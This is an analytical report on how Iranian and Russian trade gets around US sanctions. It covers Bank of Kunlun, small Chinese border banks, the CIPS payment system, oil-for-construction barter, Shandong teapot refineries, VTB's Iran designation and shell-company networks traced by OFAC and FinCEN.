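Leaked letters suggest that Kunlun has been more cautious than its reputation implies. The letters come from the files of the Mostazafan Foundation, a conglomerate that Iran's Supreme Leader controls. According to WikiIran's *Iranian Sina Bank's Millions Trapped in China* (2025), Kunlun repeatedly refused to release about 29 million yuan belonging to Sina Bank, a subsidiary of the foundation. The Iranians tried and failed to spend the money on products from a Chinese company, which is what such accounts were once for.

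These letters are imperfect evidence. WikiIran campaigns against the Iranian government and gives no dates for them. It also describes Kunlun as a joint venture between Iran and China, which does not match the ownership in CNPC Capital's reports. The sum is worth about $4 million, which is tiny compared with the oil trade. A bank could freeze the account of a conspicuous Iranian bank and still accept oil money in the name of a Hong Kong trading company. Even so, the letters are closer to direct evidence than anything in the press reports.

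Kunlun itself is doing well enough. Its assets had reached 485 billion yuan by June 2026, about 50% more than in 2017, and it still offers international settlement, trade finance and foreign exchange. Its profit for the first half of 2026 was 1.2 billion yuan, so it will probably earn less over the full year than the 2.97 billion it made in 2017. The loss of lucrative Iranian business might explain some of that fall, but so could the low interest margins that CNPC Capital complained of across its businesses.

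According to Greene, the US Treasury has stated that China now pays for Iranian oil "primarily" in yuan, and the payments reportedly often go through mid-sized Chinese banks with few connections to the dollar system. Kunlun fits that description, but so do many other Chinese banks. Several of them probably take Iranian oil money, and Kunlun may or may not still be an important one.

### Small banks on the Russian border

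Beijing had picked Kunlun for Iran, but the banks that took over Russian payments in 2024 seem to have come forward with less planning, as large Chinese banks withdrew and traders looked for others near the border. The US order of December 2023 first covered dealings with about 1,200 listed Russian companies and people. In June 2024 Washington extended it to about 4,500, including most of Russia's banks, as Koning explained. A Chinese bank could now lose its US access for accepting a transfer from Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, even for a purchase of dishwashers. Only grain, other farm products and crude oil had broad exemptions.

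Koning predicted that China might keep trade going by giving up "a sacrificial bank or two", perhaps Kunlun or a similar bank. A Russian bank with its own branch in China still needs Chinese banks to accept its payments. VTB has a branch in Shanghai, for instance, but a Chinese car maker normally keeps its money at a Chinese bank, which has to decide whether to accept a payment from VTB.

Banks and agents willing to help charged Russian importers fees of as much as 6%. At that rate, a bank that kept the whole fee would have earned $20 million on about $333 million of payments. Intermediaries probably took much of the money, and most payments may have cost less, but a rural bank with hardly any dollar business could still make a good profit for very little risk.

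Importers could often bear the 6%, especially if they could not buy the goods elsewhere. It was also much less than the 30 to 50% that Iran has reportedly lost trying to get dollars and euros. But these prices are for different services, because the Russian importer paid to get yuan to a Chinese seller, while Iran wanted a currency it could use almost anywhere.

In July 2025 the European Union's eighteenth package of sanctions against Russia barred European companies and banks from dealing with two of these banks, Heihe Rural Commercial Bank and Heilongjiang Suifenhe Rural Commercial Bank. Both are in the Chinese province across the river from Russia's far east, and they probably had little European business to lose. A US listing would have given their partners more reason to worry, because the EU does not threaten to cut foreigners off from the dollar.

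China's commerce ministry retaliated in August by forbidding Chinese organisations and individuals to deal with two Lithuanian banks, Urbo Bankas and Mano Bankas. These banks were also small, and probably neither needed China much. The retaliation had more effect as a warning, because it gave European governments reason to expect that Beijing would respond in kind if they listed a Chinese bank that mattered to European companies.

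Russian payments were still failing in June 2026, according to Sberbank. Greene reported that in March Russian banks, largely cut off from lending in dollars and euros, seemed to have too few yuan to meet importers' demand. Small banks can only partly relieve this shortage, because they can pass on the yuan that Russian exporters earn but have little of their own to lend. The large Chinese banks that could lend more are the most afraid of losing their US accounts.

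### What China's payment system can do

China's central bank launched the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) in 2015 to clear and settle international payments in yuan, according to the Atlantic Council's *Inside Tehran's toll booth*. Direct participants settle with each other in the system, and other banks connect through them. Greene noted that CIPS can carry payments between banks without relying on American or European institutions or messaging networks.

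A payment through CIPS gives American banks no chance to freeze the money, but it does not change either bank's exposure to US sanctions. A large Chinese bank that uses CIPS usually also has accounts in New York, so Washington can still punish it if an informant or a leaked invoice reveals the payment. This may be why the largest banks refused Russian business in 2024 even though CIPS was available.

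Banks like Kunlun may not need CIPS much. When a refiner and a factory both have accounts in China, yuan can move between them through domestic payment systems, even if the money passes through an Iranian bank's account. CIPS is more useful when a bank outside China wants to send or receive yuan itself.

The Atlantic Council cautioned that record traffic on CIPS in March 2026 did not show Iranian oil payments moving through it, since the system carries tens of thousands of transactions a day for many purposes. CIPS handled an average of 920.5 billion yuan a day that month, just after the war began, which was nearly 50% more than in February, but the average had fallen to 673.9 billion yuan by May. Greene thought financial transactions explained at least part of the March rise, because dollar clearing in Hong Kong rose by 31% over the same period and euro clearing by 26%.

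Yuan payments outside mainland China also go through Hong Kong's clearing system, which is linked to CIPS. In 2025 it handled about $350 billion a day, more than three times as much as CIPS but only 17% of the value of dollar payments through CHIPS in New York. Hong Kong's yuan traffic was lower in the four months after the war began than in the same months of 2024 and 2025.

The currency itself is a greater constraint than the payment system. A company that receives yuan but needs Indian rupees will usually pay more to exchange them than it would to exchange dollars. It will also find it hard to hedge against exchange-rate changes, because the market for yuan derivatives outside China is shallow. If it saves the yuan instead, it has far fewer assets to choose from than it would with dollars. Greene argued that the yuan's appeal abroad still depends heavily on how easily people can convert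 it into dollars, which leaves US authorities with considerable influence over yuan payment channels.

Iran and Russia accept the inconvenience of being paid in yuan because sanctions have taken away better options. That inconvenience matters most to sellers with a choice. One bank estimated that buyers settled about 80% of the world's oil trade in dollars in 2023. Chinese leaders have encouraged Gulf states to accept yuan for oil and gas, but trade made up only 18% of yuan payments between China and the Middle East in 2024, or about $27 billion, and most of the rest seems to have been investment. In 2023 Iraq let its banks settle trade with China in yuan but reportedly excluded oil.

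### VTB's second blocking

Two sanctioned countries can also trade in their own currencies instead of the yuan. On 14 September 2026, OFAC designated VTB, Russia's state-controlled second-largest bank, under an Iran sanctions order. According to Al-Monitor's *US hits major Russian bank VTB with Iran-linked sanctions* (2026), the US Treasury accused VTB of opening offices in Iran, establishing correspondent relationships with sanctioned Iranian banks and creating a system to settle trade in rials and roubles. It also accused VTB of working to move billions of dollars in frozen Iranian assets. In August, the Treasury had said that an employee of Iran's Shahr Bank had coordinated with VTB.

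Payments between a rouble account in Moscow and a rial account in Tehran are about as far from US power as payments can get, because neither country cooperates with Washington and the banks at both ends are already under sanctions. As with Kunlun's accounts, money that builds up on one side is useful mainly for buying from the other. This weakness is probably greater here, since Russia makes fewer of the machines and consumer goods that Iran imports from China, and Russia and Iran both export oil.

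By September 2026, the United States had little left to take from VTB. Washington first restricted the bank's access to American financing in July 2014 and put it on the SDN List after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to The Moscow Times' *США ввели новые санкции против ВТБ за помощи в обходе санкций* (2026). OFAC designated VTB again in January 2025 for operating in Russia's financial sector. The September 2026 action blocks any VTB property in the United States, as the 2022 action had already done.

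VTB's foreign partners already faced the threat of secondary sanctions before the bank's Iran designation. OFAC's *Iran-related Designation* (2026) shows the bank's entry before and after the change. The old version contained two warnings about secondary sanctions, both tied to Russia. The new one adds an address in Tehran, a label for the Iran programme and the words "Subject to Secondary Sanctions". In The Jerusalem Post's *US Treasury sanctions Russia's VTB bank, accuses it of Iran deals*, Reuters reported the Treasury's view that the Iran penalties increased the risk for foreign institutions.

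The second listing may matter most if relations between Washington and Moscow improve. If a peace agreement over Ukraine led the United States to lift its sanctions on Russian banks, VTB would still be blocked until the Treasury also removed the Iran designation. A bank in India or the Gulf that had kept its connection to VTB in the hope of a settlement now has less reason to keep it.

It could also complicate business that the Russia sanctions permit. An exemption under one sanctions programme does not automatically apply under another. A foreign bank that handles food payments with VTB under a Russian exemption would need to check whether the Iran rules allow them too. The bank might decide that the legal advice costs more than the business earns.

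According to The Moscow Times, the Russian newspaper Kommersant also expected that OFAC would now look past the formal owner or intermediary in a deal to whoever controlled the assets and benefited from them. A change of owner would then not get round the sanctions. OFAC could already investigate such arrangements under the Russia programme, so the practical difference may be small unless OFAC gives VTB's Iranian dealings more attention.

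Any further effect depends on VTB's partners. In the weeks before the designation, the Treasury had sanctioned a small Turkish investment bank, moved against Banque Misr's branches in the United Arab Emirates, and was meeting global banks to warn them about Iran. A bank in Istanbul or Dubai with dollar accounts might fear that it could be next and close its VTB account. A rural bank in Heilongjiang has much less reason to do so, and an Iranian bank with roubles at VTB has none. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised the week before to sanction a "large" bank. Choosing VTB allowed him to keep that promise without cutting off a bank that American companies still relied on.

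## What do state-owned traders and small refineries add?

Bank of Kunlun's owner had foreign business to protect, which may be why the bank pulled back from Iran in 2018. A government can avoid this problem by giving sanctioned trade to companies that do little else. The state trader Zhuhai Zhenrong was such a company, and for years it was one of China's two main importers of Iranian oil. Most of the Iranian oil bought by China now goes to small private refineries that sell their fuel inside the country.

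### Zhuhai Zhenrong

The Chinese trader Yang Qinglong set up Zhenrong in the mid-1990s with support from China's military, according to a Bloomberg profile in the Macau Daily Times. Iran was then still sending the military oil to pay for weapons from the Iran–Iraq war of 1980–1988. Zhenrong therefore seems to have grown out of a barter trade that had little need for banks.

In early 2012, the Obama administration sanctioned Zhenrong over a sale of gasoline to Iran, but the company kept importing Iranian crude and fuel oil. Reuters reports quoted by OpenSanctions put China's total imports of Iranian crude at about 429,000 barrels a day in 2013, only 2.2% less than the year before. By early 2014, Zhenrong was negotiating to buy condensate, a very light oil, under a contract that could have raised China's total imports from Iran to their highest level since 2012. These totals include purchases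 by Sinopec, the other main importer, so they don't show exactly how much Zhenrong bought. The US later suspended the 2012 sanctions, according to FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran.

The State Department sanctioned Zhenrong again in July 2019, this time for buying Iranian oil, and also penalised its general manager. The South China Morning Post reported that the company could no longer pay shippers and insurers in dollars, which ended any chance of moving into other business.

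That hurt Zhenrong but did much less harm to the trade that Washington wanted to stop. An analyst at the Beijing consultancy SIA Energy said the sanctions would have "very limited impact" because Zhenrong dealt with Iran mainly by barter (Rigzone's *US Sanctions China State Oil Trader*). According to Gulf Times (2019), analysts at ClearView Energy Partners considered the company largely disconnected from the Chinese financial system, which made the damage unlikely to spread to banks.

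The choice of target may have suited both governments. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Why China will keep importing Iranian crude, but volumes will remain limited* argued that Washington could show it was enforcing its sanctions, while China could keep importing without exposing its largest traders to them. The institute expected imports to fall slightly from about 450,000 barrels a day in the first half of 2019, but not to zero. By 2025 they had reached about 1.4 million barrels a day, according to Gornall's *Is China learning to live without Iranian oil?* (2026). Private refineries bought most of that oil, so Zhenrong's trade may have grown much less.

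The 2019 designation removed most of what Zhenrong had to lose (L in the decision rule). A company that trades only Iranian oil has no other business that a third designation could threaten. Nam Kwong, a state-owned group linked to Zhenrong, said in 2019 that it had no equity or business ties with the company. If that was true, the United States could not use Nam Kwong as an exposed owner to put pressure on Zhenrong.

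### Paying for oil with construction

Zhenrong's name came up again in October 2025, when the Wall Street Journal described a way of paying Iran without sending it money. Norman and Areddy (2025), in *How China Secretly Pays Iran for Oil and Avoids U.S. Sanctions*, set out the arrangement:

1. An Iranian-controlled seller affiliated with Naftiran Intertrade Company, an Iranian oil trader, records a sale of crude to a Chinese buyer affiliated with Zhenrong.
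2. The buyer deposits the money with Chuxin, a financial conduit so obscure that it does not appear on China's list of registered banks, according to FDD (2025).
3. Chuxin pays Chinese contractors that are building infrastructure in Iran, such as airports and refineries.
4. Sinosure, China's state export-credit insurer, insures the projects. Such insurance normally compensates a contractor or lender if the foreign customer does not pay.

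Iran ships oil and receives a building.

Some of the officials who spoke to the newspaper estimated that up to $8.4 billion passed through this channel in 2024. The US Energy Information Administration put Iran's crude exports that year at about $43 billion, and Western officials thought that roughly 90% went to China, according to Okaz, a Saudi newspaper. If these figures are right, construction paid for up to about a fifth of the oil that China bought.

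Outsiders can confirm parts of this account. The US government published its 2019 action against Zhenrong, and Sinosure is a large, well-known insurer that China's finance ministry administers. The claim that the two work with Chuxin to pay for Iranian oil rests on current and former Western officials whom the newspaper did not name. Okaz reported that these officials drew on financial documents, intelligence assessments and diplomatic channels. FDD and *China’s Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (Ayres and Tsering, 2025), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, repeat the $8.4 billion figure without the words "up to". This can make the figure look more certain than it is, since both appear to rely on the same reporting.

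If this account is right, bank sanctions have very little to target. The Treasury could accuse Kunlun of serving Iranian banks because they had accounts there. With Chuxin, the buyer, the conduit and the contractor are all Chinese. No payment needs to pass through a foreign bank, so the trade is harder to detect, which lowers p in the rule. The United States could ban correspondent accounts for Chuxin, but Chuxin probably has none.

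Sinosure and the contractors would be more promising targets. Sinosure insures Chinese exports and presumably needs foreign banks and insurers to do so. But blocking it would disrupt a lot of ordinary trade, some of it with American companies and allies. Washington may hesitate to block it for the same reason it hesitates to punish very large banks.

Other sanctioned trade also relies on barter. Ayres and Tsering cite an estimate that Russia obtained munitions worth between $1.72 billion and $5.52 billion from North Korea through barter or a mix of barter and cash. The top of that range is more than three times the bottom, which suggests how little outsiders can see of such deals. Chinese car sellers have accepted grain from Russian customers. Barter is cumbersome because each side must want what the other has, or find someone else who does. Iran and China can avoid much of this difficulty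 because oil is easy to use and Chinese companies can build almost anything Iran needs.

### Why the oil goes to small refineries

Most of Iran's oil goes to China's small independent refineries, known as teapots, which cluster in the coastal province of Shandong. They can process up to four million barrels a day, about a fifth of China's refining capacity, according to Ayres and Tsering. Teapots cannot export fuel, so they have few foreign customers to lose.

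Teapots also need cheap crude more than their state-owned competitors do, because their small retail networks force them to sell fuel at lower prices. S&P Global (2025) expected them to earn a gross margin of 45 cents a barrel in September 2025, compared with $4.92 for state refineries. Iranian Light crude then cost about $5.50 to $6 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark, while Brazil's Tupi crude cost $4 to $5 more. Switching from Iranian Light to Tupi would have added around $10 a barrel to their costs, more than 20 times the expected margin.

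This saving is G in the decision rule. A plant that processed 160,000 barrels a day and bought only Iranian oil would save nearly $600 million a year at that price difference. Few small refineries could have US business worth close to that much. Oil from Iran, Russia and Venezuela made up 92% of their imports in the first eight months of 2025. They had also largely stopped attending the industry's main conference in Singapore, where they might have met Western traders.

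Teapots do have some ties to the United States. OFAC warned in *Sanctions Risk of Dealing with Teapot Oil Refineries* (2026) that they had made dollar payments through the US financial system and acquired American technology and goods. A refinery that depends on American equipment or software could have trouble with maintenance after it is designated. The effect might take years to appear, and Chinese suppliers may be able to replace much of what the refinery loses.

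### What happened to the refineries that OFAC designated

OFAC designated Shandong Shouguang Luqing Petrochemical in March 2025, Shandong Shengxing Chemical in April, Hebei Xinhai Chemical in May and Shandong Jincheng Petrochemical in October. In April 2026 it added Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian, a much larger plant. The four refineries designated in 2025 can together process about 630,000 barrels a day, roughly a sixth of the capacity of China's small independent "teapot" refineries.

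The refiners Luqing and Shengxing had trouble receiving oil almost immediately after the US sanctioned them. The state-run Shandong Port Group turned away ships carrying their crude, according to *US' Iran-related sanctions on China refiners disrupt operations*, a Reuters report published by Baird Maritime. The port of Laizhou rejected one tanker bound for Shengxing around 21 April 2025, and the tanker unloaded on 2 May at a private terminal in neighbouring Dongying. The state oil company CNOOC also stopped supplying a 40,000-barrel-a-day refinery that Luqing operated.

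Large state banks stopped lending Luqing money to buy crude, so it turned to smaller ones. Two Asian traders dropped Luqing as a supplier. Exports of a gasoline ingredient from Laizhou, the port Luqing used for most of its shipments, fell from 83,000 tonnes in the first quarter of 2025 to nothing in April. Both refineries began selling through companies with other names. But they kept operating, and so did Hebei Xinhai. S&P Global reported that the Chinese government had offered to help sanctioned plants with practical problems, including banking. That help belongs under S in the rule because it reduces a refinery's losses.

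The designations did deter other refineries. About five plants in Shandong stopped buying Iranian oil in April 2025, two trading executives told Reuters. A source at Jincheng said in October that the company had bought none for more than half a year, according to S&P Global. Jincheng had an obvious reason to say so after OFAC designated it, but the timing fits the spring withdrawals. Other buyers were less worried. *New US sanctions to slow but not stop China's Iranian oil imports* (Chen and Tan, 2025) quotes a trader who sent one regular customer a Chinese translation of the Luqing announcement. The customer "appeared nonchalant" and asked for the latest Iranian prices.

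Hengli, which denied buying Iranian oil, had more to lose. It was one of China's largest private refiners, with revenue of 201 billion yuan in 2025. Howe and Chen (2026) reported that its Singapore trading arm, which employed about 100 people, was due to close within weeks of the designation. The chemical company Wanhua suspended a long-term agreement to buy benzene from Hengli, and traders thought Saudi Aramco might abandon a plan to buy a 10% stake. Even so, Howe and Chen expected the refinery to continue largely as usual because it sold mostly in China and bought oil in yuan. The wider group may be more exposed because its shipbuilding business won more than 100 billion yuan of orders in 2025, including from Greek, Norwegian and Japanese customers.

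China defended the refineries in public but limited its largest banks' lending to them. On 2 May 2026 the commerce ministry ordered companies not to comply with the US sanctions on the five plants. Days earlier, the financial regulator had told the largest banks to pause new yuan loans to the same plants, without calling in existing ones, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*. That left new business with the plants to banks with less to lose from US sanctions. One Shandong refiner told S&P Global (2026) that the small local banks handling payments for Iranian oil charged high fees.

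Oil terminals followed a similar pattern. Kpler (2025) found that two terminals, in Guangdong and Zhejiang, took no Iranian cargoes in the weeks after the United States sanctioned them in early 2025. But by September, some sanctioned terminals had become the main places for sanctioned tankers to unload. Once a terminal has lost its cautious customers, it has good reason to accept less cautious ones. By May 2026, cargoes arriving at Shandong's ports had returned to normal levels, even though the United States had sanctioned three port companies there the year before.

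The Beihai terminal in southern China serves a similar purpose for Russian gas. In late August 2025 it began receiving liquefied natural gas from Arctic LNG 2, a Russian plant that the United States had sanctioned in 2023 and that had struggled to find buyers. Because the cargoes went to one terminal, China's other gas importers did not have to handle them. Britain sanctioned the terminal that October, but Russian cargoes kept arriving. Unlike a trading company, a terminal cannot be moved or easily disguised as another business, so Beihai relies on having little to lose and on Chinese state support.

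### What the seller gives up

Iran has usually had to sell its oil at a discount, though the size of the discount has varied widely. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site relaying Reuters, and IranOilGas Network's *Iran's oil sales slow* give two of the more recent prices.

| Date | Iranian crude compared with Brent, per barrel | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about $2 below | Baird Maritime |
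| May 2025 | $2.30–2.40 below | Baird Maritime |
| September 2025 | $5.50–6 below | S&P Global |
| Early 2026 | $10–11 below | Newtalk |
| May 2026 | $3 above | S&P Global |
| July 2026 | $2–3 below | IranOilGas Network |

At the 2025 volume of 1.4 million barrels a day, a discount of $2 a barrel would cost Iran about $1 billion a year, and a discount of $10.50 about $5.4 billion. Ayres and Tsering give a larger discount, of $10 to $30. Shipping and middlemen may account for some of the difference, because several prices in the table are for oil delivered to Shandong, and Iran receives less. Oil on sanctioned tankers was also harder to sell, and in September 2025 it cost about $2.50 a barrel less than oil on other ships.

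Sanctions do not explain the whole discount. In July 2026, competing crudes from the Gulf sold for $5 to $8 below Brent, which made them cheaper than Iranian oil. Two months earlier, during the war, Iranian oil had sold at a premium. When sanctions on the first two teapot refineries deterred some buyers in spring 2025, the discount widened by only 30 to 40 cents a barrel, which would amount to about $150–200 million over a year.

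Iran has little choice over how to spend income it takes as construction, as with the yuan it earned through Kunlun. The contractors may also charge more because they know Iran cannot take the money elsewhere. How much this costs Iran depends on what it would have bought anyway. If Tehran had already planned to pay a Chinese company in yuan to build the airport, paying in oil frees those yuan for something else. If Iran accepts projects it does not need because it has no better use for the credit, paying in oil is more wasteful.

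The third drawback for Iran is its dependence on China. Ayres and Tsering estimate that Chinese purchases support about 45% of Iran's government budget. Iran increased its exports during an interim peace deal with the United States in mid-2026, but the teapots turned to cheaper oil from Iraq, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Iranian cargoes piled up at sea, according to AsiaOne's *Iran oil stuck at sea surges* (2026). If Iran had had many customers, it could have offered the oil to someone else.

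The refineries depend on Iran as well, but they can replace it more easily. When a US naval blockade cut off much of the supply later in 2026, teapots paid $6 to $20 a barrel above the benchmark for crude from countries such as Iraq, Angola and Brazil, Newtalk reported. This badly hurt their profits, but they could still find oil. Gornall reported that they had agreed to buy up to 20 million barrels for October and November, with Iraq one of the main suppliers.

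### Are these costs a success?

The US Treasury claims to have disrupted billions of dollars of projected Iranian oil revenue. The discounts alone make this plausible for the campaign as a whole, although the size of the loss depends on what Iran would have earned without sanctions. A government that sells at a discount, pays middlemen and takes part of its income as construction has less to spend on weapons than one paid in full in dollars, and Washington can impose these costs without stopping any cargoes.

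The trade continued despite the sanctions. In May 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to "prevent the regime from generating revenue", according to the US Treasury. S&P Global found that independent refineries imported 1.49 million barrels of Iranian crude a day in the first quarter of 2026, 3% more than a year earlier. By then four of the five designations had taken effect. Imports fell from 1.86 million barrels a day to about 1 million in September 2025, but S&P Global attributed this to refineries using up their annual import quotas.

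The sanctions therefore worked somewhat like a tax on Iran's oil, but a poor one for the United States because Chinese refineries collected much of it. Chen and Tan reported that discounted oil from Iran, Russia and Venezuela has saved these refineries billions of dollars. A bigger discount hurts Iran more, but it also raises G and makes the oil more attractive to the kind of refinery Washington is trying to deter. After OFAC designated Hengli, more independent refineries prepared for being sanctioned themselves by setting up new companies and separate bank accounts.

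## How do shell companies stay ahead of sanctions lists?

The refineries that set up spare companies after OFAC designated Hengli were copying Iran's money changers, who use shell companies to collect the country's export earnings and pay for its imports. Shell companies have no real business and hide who is paying or being paid. The US Treasury believes the money changers' networks operate through thousands of front companies, most prominently in Dubai and Hong Kong, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Two Dozen Iranian Exchange Houses and Front Companies* (2026).

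Many of these companies make payments in dollars, which pass through American banks. A shell company that does this is safe only until a bank or an investigator recognises it, because it is hidden rather than insulated. Bank of Kunlun, by contrast, could go on making yuan payments after OFAC had named it.

### Following a payment through Dubai

Exchange houses convert currencies and send money for their customers. In Iran, they often work for several sanctioned banks and exporters at once, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Shadow Banking Networks Moving Billions in Foreign Currency*. An Iranian bank may also have its own agent, known as a rahbar company, to manage its clients' foreign payments.

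The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Dismantles Iranian Regime's Global Clandestine Currency Networks* (2026) describes a network that served Iran's Shahr Bank. The bank helps large exporters, including the National Iranian Oil Company, to collect what foreign customers owe them. In outline, a payment works like this:

1. A client in Iran has money to collect abroad. Shahr Bank's rahbar company, Farab Soroush Afagh Qeshm (FSAQ), takes charge of the transaction.
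2. A team of FSAQ specialists in the Emirates handles the paperwork together with Alps International, a Dubai company that acts as a front for exchange-house business.
3. Alps International produces an invoice on the letterhead of the shell company chosen to receive the money.
4. The money goes into the shell company's bank account, and Alps International arranges further payments from there.

A payment to a shell company can look to the payer's bank like an ordinary purchase from a trading company in Hong Kong. One shell there, Oviedo Overseas, completed orders worth millions of dollars in mid-2026. Another, Cailafang in Singapore, had handled tens of millions since late 2025. In 2026, Alps International enabled transactions worth hundreds of millions of dollars in several currencies.

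Much of the money never has to enter Iran. Suppose an Iranian exporter has dirhams in Dubai and an Iranian importer owes a supplier there the same amount. An exchange house can pay the supplier with the exporter's dirhams, while the importer pays the exporter in rials in Iran. The Iran Center for Exchange of Currency and Gold matches exporters and importers this way for tens of billions of dollars of trade a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US targets Iranian 'shadow banking' financial institutes with sanctions*.

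Another exchange house, Amin Exchange, has front companies in Turkey, the Emirates and Hong Kong. The U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Networks Generating Billions for Iran's Terrorist Regime* links them to payments for shipments of oil, metals, cars and other goods, and counts cryptocurrency exchanges as part of the same shadow banking system. Amin's owner, Yousef Ebrahimi, has Turkish citizenship and a Caribbean passport as well as his Iranian one. Such passports can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but they let holders open companies and bank accounts without declaring an Iranian background. The companies themselves are cheap, so losing a passport holder or a trusted bank account probably hurts a network more than losing a company.

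### What American banks noticed

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial intelligence unit, has tried to measure the part of this business that involves the United States. Its *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025) identified about $9 billion of suspect payments that passed through correspondent accounts at American banks in 2024.

FinCEN combined the suspicious activity reports that US financial institutions must file with reports on payments that certain foreign institutions had sent through correspondent accounts. It kept only transactions of $500,000 or more whose link to Iran it could corroborate. That left 2,027 transactions, averaging about $4.4 million each.

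Companies that were probably shells sent or received 56% of the money. Typically, a Hong Kong shell with an account at a mainland Chinese bank paid another shell in Dubai. One Dubai company received more than $400 million from three Hong Kong shells between January and June. FinCEN suspected some companies of buying restricted technology for Iran. These companies received about $413 million, mostly from shells in Hong Kong, and paid it almost exclusively to electronics and technology firms.

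The $9 billion could be too low or too high. It leaves out small payments, payments the banks missed, and all payments in yuan or dirhams that never passed through an American bank. But suspicious activity reports can include lawful payments and failed attempts, and they may count the same money more than once as it moves from an oil trader to one shell and then to another. Dividing the $9 billion by Iran's $43 billion of crude exports that year would therefore not show what share of the oil trade used dollars.

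In a November 2026 update, FinCEN identified about $14.7 billion of activity potentially linked to Iranian shadow banking between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026). That is about $735 million a month, compared with $750 million a month in 2024, before the Trump administration began its "maximum pressure" campaign. FinCEN also found that the methods used had changed little.

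The campaign may have had some effect even though the total stayed flat, because banks that receive more warnings may report a larger share of what passes through them. The main route has also probably shrunk while others have grown. In 2024, Hong Kong companies banking mostly in mainland China sent about $3.1 billion to companies in the Emirates. In the 20 months covered by the update, banks in mainland China sent about $2.6 billion of flagged money to banks in the Emirates, though the two analyses sort payments differently.

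### Hidden companies and the banks they use

Shell companies reduce the chance of punishment (p in the decision rule) for banks that, unlike insulated banks, have plenty to lose. A bank with $2 billion of US business would accept a $20 million profit only if it thought the risk of punishment was below 1%. A convincing invoice from a shell company in Hong Kong can keep the risk that low, or keep the bank from noticing it.

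A shell company has almost nothing to lose, since its owners can abandon it and forfeit only some fees and whatever money is in its account. Threatening it therefore does little, but warning its bank may work well. The bank can close the account on suspicion, without the evidence that OFAC needs for a designation. FinCEN's warning signs include recent incorporation, large payments with no clear purpose, little or no online presence, and an address shared with a company already on the list.

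Banque Misr, through its branches in the Emirates, is the clearest example of a bank with dollar access that handled such money. The U.S. Treasury's *Iran's Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast* estimates that the branches processed about $1.8 billion between January 2024 and June 2026 for 103 companies that may belong to Iranian networks. Unlike the ban on Kunlun, FinCEN's proposed ban would take away dollar access that the bank uses. Other Gulf banks with similar customers have the same reason to review their accounts.

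Warning a bank does less when the bank is part of the scheme. On 4 September 2026 the Treasury sanctioned Golden Global, an investment bank founded in Istanbul in 2019. The Treasury accused the bank and its related entities of being set up to move Iran's oil revenue from China to Turkey and turn it into cash and gold (Amiri and Wilks, 2026, *U.S. sanctions Turkish bank, accusing it of helping Iran transfer oil revenue*). It also said Golden Global "knowingly offered" services to Iranian financial entities, including some that Washington had sanctioned in 2022.

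Cash and gold are useful to Iran because whoever holds them doesn't need a bank. The Treasury had described a related scheme in the spring, in which a financier for the Lebanese group Hezbollah traded Iranian oil for Venezuelan gold. Smugglers then took the gold from Tehran to Turkey to sell. With Golden Global, however, the money first had to come from China through the banking system, where other banks could refuse to send it.

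If the accusation is right, Golden Global looked more like an expendable bank than a deceived one. Most Turks had never heard of it, and a bank built for Iranian business would have had little other business to protect. Halkbank, by contrast, is a large Turkish state bank. The day before, it announced a settlement with the US Justice Department, ending a nine-year case over roughly $20 billion of Iranian oil revenue.

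### A listing takes longer than a new company

To designate a shell company, OFAC has to connect it to Iran, usually by tracing payments, invoices and people across several countries. This can take months or years. Registering a company in Hong Kong or Dubai usually takes days or weeks, although getting it a bank account can take longer. A network can also prepare replacements in advance.

The Treasury does not publish how long its investigations last, but its announcements give some idea. On 19 May 2026 OFAC blocked 19 tankers and gave the year each had carried Iranian cargo or begun to carry it. The year was 2026 for five of them, 2025 for eleven, 2024 for two and 2023 for one, so some were listed within five months of carrying the cargo, while another had carried Iranian gas for more than two years. The delay can be longer for companies. The refiner Shandong Shengxing paid an Iranian front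 company more than $800 million between March 2020 and January 2023, but OFAC did not designate it until April 2025.

A new company can quickly take over from a sanctioned one. OFAC designated much of the shipping network of Mohammad Hossein Shamkhani, an Iranian oil magnate, in July 2025. One of its companies, Marvise, then shifted its operations to another Dubai firm, Helmatic. The U.S. Treasury added Helmatic to the list in April 2026, about nine months after Marvise (*Economic Fury Targets Illicit Oil Smuggling Network Run by Iranian Regime Elite*). In the same network, a company called Meritron replaced the designated firm Teodor in a deal to buy two new ships from South Korea, and put tens of millions of dollars towards building them.

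FSAQ, the agent in the Shahr Bank network, kept operating after it was sanctioned. OFAC designated it in late April 2026 in a round of 35 targets, according to Kurdistan24's *U.S. Treasury Department Sanctions 35 Linked to Iran's 'Shadow Banking' Network*. In mid-2026 it was still completing payments through Oviedo Overseas, a shell company that OFAC had not yet listed. The network had to keep FSAQ's name off the paperwork, and it used Oviedo to do so. OFAC listed Oviedo in early August, a little over three months after it designated FSAQ.

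A shell company may be worth setting up even if OFAC names it after three months. The Dubai company in FinCEN's data received over $400 million in about half a year, and at that rate a shell could take in some $200 million before it was named. Most networks could easily afford to register another.

Ships are harder to replace, since a tanker costs millions and keeps its registration number when its owner renames it. Owners partly avoid this problem by giving each ship its own company. The 19 tankers had 19 different owners, seven of them registered in the Marshall Islands and five in Hong Kong. If OFAC lists one owner, the other ships can keep sailing until OFAC lists them too.

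OFAC has responded by listing more often. By early August 2026 it had taken eight actions that year against Iran's shadow banking system. The July round covered three more exchange houses, their managing partners and associated front companies, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. Squeezes Iran's Regime Financiers and Shadow Banking Networks* (2026). On 23 November OFAC added more than two dozen exchange houses, companies and people, including firms in the Emirates, Turkey and Hong Kong, according to Shalal's *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks* (2026). One of them, Recaz Star in Dubai, had sent and received hundreds of payments worth more than $170 million, dealing with people linked to Sadaf Exchange, which the Treasury ties to Iran's military.

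Listing two dozen of the thousands of front companies could interrupt a lot of trade if they are the busiest ones, at least until their clients move to others. Most front companies probably do very little, since FinCEN found that 166 companies conducted 95% of the activity in its 2024 data.

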